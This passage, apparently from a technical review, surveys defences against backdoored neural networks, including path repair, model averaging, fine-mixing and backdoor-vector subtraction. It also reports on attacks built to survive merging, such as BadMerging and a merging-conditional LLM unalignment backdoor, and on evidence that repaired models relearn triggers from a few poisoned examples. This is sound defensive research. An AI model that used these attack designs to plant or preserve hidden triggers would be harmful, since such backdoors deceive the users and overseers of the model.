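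Peng and colleagues count any ASR below 15% as a success, a generous standard. The Blended attack at 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 12.46%, so its trigger would work on about 1,120 of 9,000 test images. Moving t closer to 0.5 or adding rounds further lowers ASR, but also accuracy.

Path repair can train the curve with whatever loss the model was originally trained with, so the defender doesn't always need labels. Peng and colleagues repaired image encoders trained with SimCLR, which learns features by comparing altered copies of unlabelled images. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and used to classify house numbers, ordinary mode-connectivity repair left an ASR of 65.58% and the symmetry-based version left 10.26%. On CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the symmetry-based version brought ASR below 2% in every test, but it used about 120,000 clean captioned images.

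Peng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the method. As in the earlier adaptive attack, the attacker trains a whole curve on clean and poisoned data and adjusts both endpoints, but releases only one of them. The repair still worked, and the backdoor loss again rose along the defender's curve. The attacker cannot determine that curve in advance because the defender creates a new endpoint by reordering the neurons and trains a new bend without any triggered images.

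## Averaging a backdoored model with other models

Model merging combines several networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. Engineers use it to improve accuracy or to give one model the skills of several. In the simplest version, each merged weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the original models. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed this average as a backdoor repair. Unlike path repair, which trains a curve between two models, averaging requires no training and no clean data. The defender only needs other models for the same task, and those models may have backdoors of their own.

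### How averaging shrinks a backdoor

If W_p holds the suspect model's weights and W_1 to W_(n−1) hold those of the other models, the merged weights are

W′ = (W_p + W_1 + … + W_(n−1)) / n

Suppose five models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, in which a certain weight is 0.50. The ordinary task raises the weight by 0.10 in all five models, and a backdoor raises it by another 0.50 in one of them. The weight is then 0.60 in the four clean models and 1.10 in the backdoored one, so the average is (4 × 0.60 + 1.10) / 5 = 0.70. The merged model keeps all of the 0.10 added by the ordinary task, which all five models share, but only a fifth of the 0.50 added by the backdoor.

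ASR doesn't also have to fall to a fifth. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a trigger works whenever it raises the target class's score even slightly above the correct class's. Suppose the backdoor adds 8 points to the target class's score and averaging n models reduces this to 8/n. Suppose also that on ten triggered inputs, the correct class would lead the target class without the backdoor by 1.0, 1.5, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 points.

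| Models averaged | Points added by the backdoor | ASR | ASR if it fell in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |

Averaging two models halves the backdoor's effect on the score but doesn't correct a single answer. Averaging four corrects eight of the ten.

The example assumes that scores change in proportion to the weights. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, explain when this is roughly true. If two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ started from the same pre-trained network, mixing their weights gives nearly the same features as mixing their features:

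f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α · f(θ₁) + (1 − α) · f(θ₂)

The error is at most ½ · α(1 − α) · λ · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where λ is an upper bound on how sharply the features curve as the weights change. This error bound is largest for an equal mix and quadruples when the distance between the models' weights doubles.

Where the approximation fails, averaging can reduce a backdoor's effect to less than the backdoored model's share of the average. If the backdoor depends on one changed weight leading into a neuron and another leading out, averaging with a clean model halves both changes and can cut their combined effect to a quarter.

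A test on language models shows a similar threshold. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor designed for merged models had an ASR of 91.67% after averaging two models, more than 87.5% with three, and zero with seven.

### Results on text classifiers

Arora and colleagues mostly tested BERT models fine-tuned to judge film reviews (SST-2), detect offensive language (OLID), sort news by topic (AG News) or decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They used five attacks, usually with a 20% poisoning rate. The triggers were rare words (BadNet), a fixed sentence (InsertSent), an unusual sentence structure (Syntactic), substituted synonyms (LWS) and words associated with the target class (BITE). The table gives the ASR on film reviews.

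| Attack | No repair | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Those five and a clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

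Averaging five backdoored models weakened the backdoors more than averaging one of them with a clean model. Each model had a different trigger, so for any one trigger the other four were effectively clean, and the model with that trigger made up a fifth of the average instead of half. Clean accuracy was about 93% in every merged model.

Some of the remaining ASRs look high partly because even a clean model often gives these triggered texts the target label, as the last column shows. With all six models merged, the average ASR was 23.1% on film reviews, compared with 18.4% for a clean model. On news topics, the figures were 2.8% and 2.1%. The gap was wider on QNLI, at 26.5% and 15.4%.

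Averaging worked about as well at low poisoning rates, where several other repairs failed, as at high ones. Against LWS on film reviews, it left an ASR of 26.8% at a 1% poisoning rate and 32.0% at 20%.

Averaging also worked on language models that generate text. One backdoored model produced a malicious string on 98.5% of triggered prompts, and averaging it with a clean model reduced this to 2.0%. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, the clean model scored 61.8, the backdoored model 50.0 and the averaged model 55.5. A defender who knew which model was clean would therefore do better to use it alone, so averaging is more useful when the defender has several models and trusts none of them.

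### Choosing the other models

The choice of models can matter as much as their number. Arora and colleagues averaged backdoored film-review models with clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews. When they added one clean model, InsertSent's ASR was 23.9% with the Amazon model and 99.4% with the IMDB model, although the backdoored model counted for half of the average in both cases. BadNet's ASR was 78.0% to 99.5% with one clean model, 22.3% to 53.8% with two, and 13.1% with all three.

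BadNet's clean accuracy stayed between 91.0% and 91.7% in all these combinations, so it gave no sign that one extra model was too few.

Training length also matters. Averaging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three left an ASR of 67.3%, much higher than with other combinations of training lengths. Longer training probably moved the backdoored weights further, so half of that change was still large. When six models were averaged, differences in training length had much less effect.

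The models must have the same architecture and, in this method, perform the same task. They must also start training from the same weights, because averaging separately trained networks can ruin accuracy. Fine-tuning usually changes a pre-trained network too little to cause this problem.

The backdoors must differ as well. If three of five models had learned the same backdoor from one poisoned public dataset, the average could keep three fifths of the weight change. Arora and colleagues gave every backdoored model a different trigger, so their results don't cover this case. Averaging also can't dilute a backdoor that all the models inherited from the pre-trained network.

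### Mixing in the original pre-trained weights

Suitable fine-tuned models may be hard to find, but the pre-trained network behind a suspect model is often public. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, had already used the original BERT weights to repair backdoored classifiers. Their method keeps a random share ρ of the backdoored weights and resets the rest to their pre-trained values:

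w_mix = m ⊙ w_backdoored + (1 − m) ⊙ w_pretrained

Here m is 1 for each weight the defender keeps and 0 for each weight the defender resets. Ordinary pruning would instead set the discarded weights to zero. Mixing alone greatly reduces accuracy, so the defender then fine-tunes the network on a small clean set (64 examples in most tests).

A larger ρ keeps more accuracy but also more of the backdoor. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues raised ρ until clean accuracy passed a chosen threshold, usually 2 to 3 points below normal for sentiment tasks. In one film-review test, the best value was about 0.2, so roughly four fifths of the weights came from the original BERT. A defender can follow this rule without knowing the trigger, but needs more than 64 labelled examples to measure accuracy this precisely, because one mistake in 64 lowers accuracy by 1.6 points.

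Rare trigger words need separate treatment. BERT stores a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding, and fine-tuning may never correct the embedding of a word that is missing from the clean set. The defender therefore calculates

‖δ_i‖ / log(max(f_i, 20))

for each word i, where δ_i is the change in its embedding since pre-training and f_i is its frequency in ordinary text. A trigger word stands out because its embedding has changed a lot for such a rare word. In one film-review model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their pre-trained embeddings.

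Across seven attacks on each of three sentiment tasks, fine-mixing reduced the average ASR from 100% to between 12.0% and 17.9%. Average accuracy fell by 1.7 to 2.2 points. Plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning left almost every backdoor intact. The backdoored weights were still useful. Fine-tuning the original BERT on the same 64 film reviews gave only 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 89.5% after fine-mixing.

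Fine-mixing was less effective on tasks that compare two sentences. On duplicate-question recognition, one backdoor kept an ASR of 88.7% after fine-mixing with 64 examples. With 512 examples, the ASR was 37.8%, but accuracy fell from 89.7% to 80.3%. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues suggest that in such cases all the accurate networks near the backdoored one also have a high ASR, so the defender has to move further away and needs more data to recover accuracy.

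### Backdoors built to survive merging

Averaging works against ordinary backdoors because their designers expected people to use the backdoored model unchanged. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *BadMerging* on image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP. Existing attacks had ASRs near 100% in the original models but below 20% after merging, because merging scaled down each model's weight changes.

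They then designed an attack that keeps working however much merging shrinks the attacker's contribution. Its ASR exceeded 90% in merged models, even though the attacker supplied only one of the models being combined and knew neither the others nor the merging method. The trigger exploits weaknesses already present in the shared pre-trained network, and the backdoored model then reinforces the trigger's effect.

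Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, offer a way to compare the two kinds of backdoor. They define a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one fine-tuned for the same task:

BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Adding λ times the vector to a clean model's weights hardly changes its accuracy on clean inputs, but the attack success rate rises sharply as λ grows. Averaging a backdoored model with n − 1 others reduces λ to about 1/n.

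Pawlak and colleagues merged one model carrying a BadNets or BadMerging backdoor with several clean ones. The table gives the ASR after merging.

| Models merged | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | BadNets, ImageNet100 | BadMerging, CIFAR-100 | BadMerging, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten for the same task | 0.2% | 0.3% | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Six for the same task | 0.3% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 97.0% |
| Six for different tasks | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

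Merging weakens a fixed-pattern backdoor such as BadNets because only one model has learned the pattern. It is much less effective against BadMerging, whose trigger exploits something all the models inherited. Merging in models for the same task gradually weakens this trigger, but models for different tasks interfere with it less because they change the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

The two papers differ on how much the attacker's model contributes. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that the trigger alone was not enough for a successful attack. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers could work even when every merged model was clean. Results from Zhu, Hu and colleagues suggest that both the trigger and the attacker's model matter. In their test, the attacker supplied a model for one task and targeted another, car recognition. The trigger had an ASR of 79.3% in the separate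 car model, and merging in the attacker's model raised it to 98.4%.

A fixed pattern can also survive merging if the attacker prepares for it. Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors into one and raised the BadNets ASR to 100% in mergers of six models. In mergers of ten, the ASR was only 12.2% on CIFAR-100 and 29.5% on ImageNet100, so adding clean models still weakened the attack.

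### Subtracting a known backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues found that BadMerging vectors resembled one another, and that adding a BadNets vector made BadMerging more effective. Subtracting a similar backdoor vector might therefore weaken an attack. In their defence, Injection BV Subtraction, the defender plants a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, in their own model, calculates its vector, and subtracts a multiple of that vector during merging. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target class.

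With ten models merged, subtracting half the vector reduced BadMerging's ASR from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet100. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. The defence barely affected the strongest combined attack on ImageNet100, which still had an ASR of 99.1%. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline.

Subtraction did worse when Zhu, Hu and colleagues tested it on a merged model covering six tasks. It reduced BadMerging's ASR on the target task from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%. They argue that subtraction also removes weight changes that the ordinary tasks need. Shared Adversarial Unlearning, a repair designed for single models, left an ASR of 63.0%.

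Their own method, Linear Feature Path Minimization, trains an additional model to resist changes that behave like triggers, then mixes it into the merged one. In the same test, the resulting model had an ASR of 0.5% and an average accuracy of 58.7%. But the method loses the main advantage of averaging, because the defender has to train a model and needs a separate set of images. Zhu, Hu and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

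## What each repair costs in clean data, accuracy and tuning

Averaging needs no clean images or training, but the defender has to find other suitable models. Most other repairs need only the suspect model and a clean set, usually 5% of the training data. The defender must also choose their settings without being able to measure the attack success rate (ASR).

### Eight repairs under the same conditions

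Lin and colleagues compared their own repair with eight other defences on PreAct-ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, using eight different backdoors and a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives the results and what each repair requires. It omits Neural Cleanse, one of the nine methods compared, because that defence tries to reconstruct the trigger. The test did not include the last four repairs, so their rows give only the requirements.

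The accuracy column averages the drops in accuracy for BadNets, Blended, LF, SSBA and Trojan. It leaves out Input-Aware, SIG and WaNet because plain fine-tuning raises the accuracy of those models, which would hide how much accuracy a repair removes.

| Repair | Clean images | Accuracy lost | Average ASR left | Attacks with ASR below 10% | Training and other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
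| Plain fine-tuning | 2,500 | 0.9 points | 34.8% | 4 of 8 | One round of training |
| Fine-pruning | 2,500 | 0.4 points | 54.7% | 2 of 8 | Pruning, then one round of training |
| Attention distillation | 2,500 | 1.2 points | 33.0% | 3 of 8 | Two rounds of training, for teacher and student |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 2,500 | 0.4 points | 36.5% | 3 of 8 | Learning one mask per neuron |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | None | 1.1 points | 78.0% | 1 of 8 | No training |
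| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 250 | 3.6 points | 29.3% | 4 of 8 | Reverse training, then learning masks |
| I-BAU | 2,500 | 5.1 points | 17.4% | 5 of 8 | Repeated searches for a harmful perturbation |
| Unlearning weight changes | 2,500 | 1.5 points | 2.2% | 8 of 8 | Reverse training, then fine-tuning |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 1,000 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | One round of training with a new final layer |
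| FT-SAM | 2,500 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Two gradient calculations per step |
| Mode-connectivity repair | 2,500 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | A second model and a long round of training |
| Averaging | None | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Other models for the same task |

The average ASR can be misleading because the same repair can work well against one attack and fail against another. Attention distillation averaged 33.0%, with ASRs below 4% for BadNets, Input-Aware and Trojan but 77.40% for SSBA and 97.69% for Blended. Plain fine-tuning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning were similarly inconsistent, and both left ASRs above 50% for Blended, LF and SSBA. Fine-pruning varied most among the repairs in the table, from 0.04% for Input-Aware to 99.26% for Blended.

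Channel-Lipschitz pruning left seven of the eight backdoors with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 68%. I-BAU was more consistent, with a highest remaining ASR of 50.53%, but it reduced accuracy the most.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning could remove too little or too much. For SIG on CIFAR-10, it left accuracy and ASR unchanged to two decimal places. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced ASR to 0.11% or less for BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware, LF and SSBA, but it also lowered accuracy from about 56% to between 15.57% and 49.18%.

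Only Lin and colleagues' own repair brought every ASR below 10%, and it used the same main settings for all eight attacks. For BadNets and Blended, they also varied the share of neurons selected (1% to 90%) and the share of weights zeroed (40% to 80%). ASR stayed very low and accuracy stayed close to its best over a wide range, probably because fine-tuning repairs most of the damage.

Some of the differences between repairs may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack's strength often varies a lot between repeats because the attacker picks the images to poison at random. In their comparison, Lin and colleagues give a single figure for each combination of attack and repair, with no measure of this variation.

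### Other datasets, poisoning rates and networks

In the expanded 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, with five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and four network designs. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 combinations, or about three quarters. Some combinations are impossible. For example, SIG cannot reach a 10% poisoning rate on Tiny ImageNet because no class makes up 10% of the data.

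On PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% poisoning, most defences kept accuracy close to its original level, so they differed mainly in how much of the backdoor they removed. Most removed BadNets easily, but the 2017 Blended attack resisted most of them on all four datasets.

Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB, possibly because a 5% clean set contains very different numbers of images per class across these datasets.

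| Dataset | Training images | 5% clean set | Classes | Clean images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 10 | 250 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | About 1,960 | 43 | About 46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 25 |

This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has as few clean images per class as Tiny ImageNet and did not show the same decline.

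A repair's effect on accuracy can also depend on the dataset. In tests by Lin and colleagues, attention distillation raised average accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 56.22% to 46.77% on Tiny ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.63%.

The effect of the poisoning rate depends on the repair. ASR was highest at medium rates after plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation, but mostly rose with the poisoning rate after channel-Lipschitz pruning. Wu and colleagues suggest that a higher rate involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to prune enough of them without losing accuracy. This explanation fits the method's weakness on layers with several unusually large channels.

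Adversarial Neuron Pruning and I-BAU did relatively well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. Against the SIG attack, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 328 neurons at a 5% rate and 466 at 10%. Triggered images still formed a tight group in the network's features at 5% but not at 10%.

Wu and colleagues measured only ASR in this comparison, so a model ruined by Adversarial Neuron Pruning would have looked like a success. The method's good results at low poisoning rates therefore may not conflict with the earlier finding that it ruined a BadNets model with 0.5% poisoning.

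Comparisons between network designs have a similar problem, because an attack can be weaker on one design before any repair. Wu and colleagues found that SSBA, WaNet and another attack whose trigger varies between images generally had lower ASRs on VGG19-BN than on the other two designs they compared, which both have residual connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. Weaker attacks may therefore partly explain low ASRs after repair on VGG19-BN, including Adversarial Neuron Pruning's much better average there. However, Blended was about equally strong on all three designs.

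### How few clean images are enough

Li and colleagues, who developed attention distillation, varied the clean set from 1% to 20% of the training data. With 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%), distillation left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 35.93% over six attacks and lowered accuracy by 4.69 points. With the usual 2,500 images, ASR was 7.22% and accuracy fell by 2.66 points. With 10,000 images, distillation and mode-connectivity repair both brought ASR close to zero, while plain fine-tuning left ASR about 10 points higher.

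Fine-pruning gained almost nothing from the extra images, which Li and colleagues again attribute to the small size of their network.

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed mode-connectivity repair, tested it against their white-block backdoors with as few as 50 clean images. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet for SVHN. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR).

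| Clean images | CIFAR-10, path repair | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | SVHN, path repair | SVHN, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |
| 1,000 | 83% / 0.8% | 82% / 0.9% | 94% / 3% | 94% / 7% |
| 500 | 80% / 1.5% | 78% / 0.5% | 93% / 3.6% | 91% / 29% |
| 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |
| 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% |

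On CIFAR-10, a smaller clean set mainly lowered accuracy, and both fine-tuning and path repair still removed the backdoor with only five images per class. On SVHN, fine-tuning no longer removed the backdoor when the clean set was small. With 250 images, the two repairs gave the same accuracy, so a defender could not have told the repaired networks apart, but fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 63%, compared with 4.3% for path repair.

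The SVHN result isn't due to the dataset alone. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 0.7% with 2,500 images to 19% with 500, while path repair kept it at 1.3%.

A third repair, a standard compression method, removes the filters with the least effect on accuracy and then retrains the network. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, it left the VGG network 81% accurate, far better than either of the other repairs did. But the attack success rate was 82%, so a defender who chose among the three by clean accuracy would have picked the one that still had a working backdoor.

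Repairing even a heavily damaged model can be better than training a new one on the same clean images. A VGG network trained from scratch reached only 50% accuracy with 2,500 of these images and 20% with 50.

The choice of point on the path also matters more when the clean set is small. Zhao and colleagues trained ten paths for the CIFAR-10 ResNet with different random starts and learning rates, and measured four points on each. Average accuracy ranged from 78.8% to 87% across the four points with 2,500 images, and from 36.9% to 69% with 50. The average ASR was at most 3.2% at all four points, so a poor choice would have lowered accuracy rather than left the backdoor in place. Results also varied more between runs with the smaller set. At the most accurate point, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points with 2,500 images and 1.9 points with 50.

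Other repairs need different amounts of clean data, so there is no general minimum. Feature Shift Tuning still worked with 50 images, while super-fine-tuning removed a Blended backdoor with 10,000 images but not with 5,000. More clean data can also give worse results, as it did with Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

In both sweeps, the clean images came from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues used clean training images, and Zhao and colleagues used part of the test set. A defender who collects images elsewhere may get different results. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that backdoors disappeared faster when the incoming images changed more, so images from another source might help remove a backdoor, but they could also reduce accuracy on the original task.

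### How much training each repair takes

The running times in the papers come from different hardware, so it is easier to compare how many images each repair processes, which is the number of clean images multiplied by the number of epochs. The table uses the settings from the original CIFAR-10 experiments and includes ordinary training for comparison.

| Procedure | Clean images | Epochs | Images processed |
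|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Shift Tuning | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Attention distillation | 2,500 | 20, including the teacher's | 50,000 |
| Mode-connectivity repair | 2,500 | 100 | 250,000 |
| Symmetry-based path repair | 2,500 | 1,200 | 3,000,000 |
| Training a model on BackdoorBench | 50,000 | 100 | 5,000,000 |

These counts are only a rough guide. FT-SAM calculates two gradients for each batch, and attention distillation also runs each image through the frozen teacher. The figure for mode-connectivity repair leaves out the work of producing the second model, which is unnecessary only if the defender already has one.

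Most of these repairs take little computation compared with training the original model. The exception is symmetry-based path repair, which processes more than half as many images as training did, so a defender without the computing power to train a network might struggle to use it.

The defender may need to run a repair several times to try different settings. Trying ten learning rates takes ten times as much training as trying one, and the defender still can't measure which one left the lowest ASR.

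### Choosing settings without the trigger

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 VGG network on 1,000 clean images with different learning rates. At 0.01, the network was more accurate than after path repair but kept an attack success rate (ASR) of about 40%. A larger rate of 0.05 lowered ASR faster but could also reduce accuracy a lot. A defender who looked only at accuracy would probably choose the smaller rate.

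Attention distillation has a similar problem with β, the weight that sets how closely the student must imitate the teacher. Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack. They found that larger values removed more of the backdoor but could also severely reduce the network's accuracy, which fell by more than 50 points when β was 50,000.

They suggest that a defender increase β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This rule doesn't require the trigger, but it works only if some value of β removes the backdoor before accuracy falls too far. That may not be the case against Blended, where Wu and colleagues found that weak distillation did not lower ASR and strong distillation severely reduced accuracy.

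Choosing β for each attack may also have given attention distillation an advantage in the original comparison, because Li and colleagues did not adjust the two competing methods to each backdoor. They set the amount of fine-pruning so that the pruned network's accuracy matched that of their own method, and they used the point t = 0.3 for path repair against every attack.

For path repair, the best t varies with the dataset and the network, but Zhao and colleagues give a rule for choosing it using accuracy alone. The defender moves along the path from an endpoint until test-set accuracy is 6 points below that endpoint's. This avoids the accurate networks near the backdoored endpoints.

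The 6-point figure came from looking at where the paper's own attacks stopped working, so it may not suit other backdoors. The endpoints of the paper's CIFAR-10 VGG path were 85% and 87% accurate, so a defender who followed the rule would choose a network with an accuracy of about 79% to 81%. That is considerably lower than the 88% the paper reported for the network at t = 0.1.

A defender without a large test set has to estimate accuracy from the clean set itself. Zhao and colleagues recommend five-fold cross-validation. The defender splits the clean images into five groups, trains a path on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every group has been used for testing. Because these estimates are less stable, they raise the acceptable drop in accuracy to 10 points. They also advise using more than 50 clean images. With 50, each test group has only ten, so one mistake changes its accuracy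 by 10 points.

Small test sets also cause problems for other stopping rules. Fine-pruning stops after accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points, and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning after about 2. If a defender holds back 500 images to measure accuracy, a 2-point loss is only ten extra mistakes. Holding back more images makes the estimate more reliable but leaves fewer for the repair.

A poorly chosen setting does more harm in some methods than in others. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence and tested it against BadNets and Blended. The pruning thresholds of Adversarial Neuron Pruning and channel-Lipschitz pruning very strongly affected both ASR and accuracy, while I-BAU's setting made little difference. By this measure, I-BAU is easier to use than either pruning method, though it usually reduces accuracy more.

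Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor so that the defender has an ASR to measure, but the result depends on which backdoor the defender plants. They used BadNets, which is among the easiest to remove. Settings just strong enough for BadNets could leave Blended or SSBA almost intact, so a defender would do better to tune the repair against several backdoors, including some that are usually hard to remove.

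## Evidence that repaired models keep the backdoor

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not show whether a repair removed the backdoor from the weights or only stopped the original trigger from working. To find out, researchers have retrained repaired models on a few poisoned images, compared their activations with those of the backdoored model, and altered the trigger.

These tests require different kinds of access. Retraining requires access to change the model's weights. Comparing activations requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model, so in practice only researchers who planted the backdoor can do it. Altering the trigger doesn't change the model, and in the most restricted version the attacker can only send the model images and read its scores.

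### Retraining on a handful of poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with five methods, then trained each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Nearly all of these images were clean, but a few had the original trigger and the target label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the clean-label attack. The original attacks had typically poisoned 2,500 images.

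The researchers gave two other models the same retraining. One was a clean model that had never learned the trigger. The other was the backdoored model after exact purification. This method fine-tunes the model on clean images, with the real trigger added to a tenth of them and their correct labels kept. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't do this, but it provides a benchmark for other repairs.

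The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. Each cell gives the ASR before retraining, then after it.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.57% / 0.20% | 0.90% / 8.12% | 0.61% / 1.26% | 0.81% / 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% / 1.08% | 3.37% / 4.93% | 0.53% / 2.47% | 0.52% / 0.41% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.24% / 100% | 0.30% / 54.93% | 0.44% / 82.74% | 0.92% / 97.92% |
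| I-BAU | 1.61% / 100% | 5.77% / 100% | 1.63% / 93.99% | 2.49% / 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% / 100% | 2.01% / 78.93% | 4.80% / 72.20% | 3.14% / 97.91% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.78% / 100% | 0.81% / 99.87% | 0.63% / 85.53% | 0.41% / 90.36% |

The fifth method, which reconstructs the trigger, did no better. Across all the datasets, networks and poisoning rates in the main comparison, retraining brought average ASR back to about 82% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 85% after Feature Shift Tuning.

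Feature Shift Tuning shows that ASR before retraining (the first number in each cell) is a poor predictor of ASR after retraining (the second). Its average ASR was slightly lower than the clean model's before retraining and about 94% afterward. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, so a user who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

With 10 to 35 poisoned images, models repaired with Feature Shift Tuning also returned to attack success rates of 60% to 100% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while clean models stayed below 3%.

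Results varied more between networks. Retraining raised the BadNets ASR of the I-BAU model to only 17.94% on a ResNet-50, compared with 100% on the ResNet-18. Retraining did not restore the backdoor in one Blended model, which had been repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning at a 1% poisoning rate. Its ASR after retraining was 0.82%, lower than the clean model's 2.77%. Pruning may have removed that backdoor, or one poisoned image may have been too few to bring it back.

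### Why the test needs a clean model

Any network will learn the trigger if it is retrained on enough poisoned images, so a high ASR after such retraining would not be evidence that the repair left the backdoor in place. Retraining the clean model in the same way measures how much of the new ASR comes from the retraining itself.

Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images low because too many would also raise the clean model's ASR. They used five for BadNets, since ten would have raised it significantly. The test therefore measures how quickly a model relearns the trigger, and it separates repaired models from clean ones only within a fairly narrow range of poisoned-image counts.

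An experiment on language models shows how easily an evaluator could miss that range. Fu and Gao (*Suppression Is Not Erasure*, 2026) repaired backdoored LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that adapt a model to a task, and then retrained them on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, ASR had returned to between 91.7% and 100% for most repairs, while a clean base model was still at zero. After two epochs, the clean base model had also reached 100%, so an evaluator who measured only then would have found no difference between a repaired model and one that had never had a backdoor.

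The choice of clean model matters too. Fu and Gao retrained an adapter previously trained only on harmless data, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 41.7% after two epochs. The earlier training had made the poisoned examples harder to learn.

The clean model has a different training history from the repaired models, so it could learn the trigger more slowly for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The exactly purified model started from the same backdoored weights as the repaired models and still resisted relearning, so starting from backdoored weights does not by itself make a model relearn the trigger quickly. It is a strict comparison, though, because it was trained to give correct answers when the trigger was present, which could slow relearning even more than removing the backdoor would. In the table, one poisoned Blended image raised the clean model's ASR to 8.12% and the exactly purified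 model's to only 4.93%.

These results are strong evidence that the repairs left part of the backdoor in the weights, because a repaired model relearned the backdoor from five images and a clean model trained on the same five did not learn it. Min and colleagues call resistance to this kind of relapse post-purification robustness. They attribute the lack of it to repaired weights staying close to the backdoored weights along a path in weight space.

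Other groups have found similar relapses. Zhu and colleagues tested post-purification robustness in 2026 on models that included a vision transformer. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning failed, as Shared Adversarial Unlearning did. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, also from 2026, reports high attack success rates after pruned vision-language models were re-poisoned with as few as 50 samples.

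Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on who trains the model next. An outsider can't retrain a model that someone else is running. But users often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and an attacker could get a few poisoned images into that data without touching the weights.

### Comparing activations with the backdoored model

In their 2024 paper on reactivation, Zhu and colleagues looked inside repaired models without retraining them. They introduced the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares how a repaired model and the original backdoored model respond to triggered images. The calculation has three steps:

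1. In each layer of the backdoored model, the researchers find the neurons whose output the trigger changes most, using the trigger-activated change described earlier. They record the activations of the same neurons in the backdoored, repaired and clean models.
2. They measure how similar the activations of two models are with centred kernel alignment. This method checks whether two sets of neurons treat the same images as alike. A score of 1 means that the patterns match.
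3. They rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

Written as a formula, this is

coefficient = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

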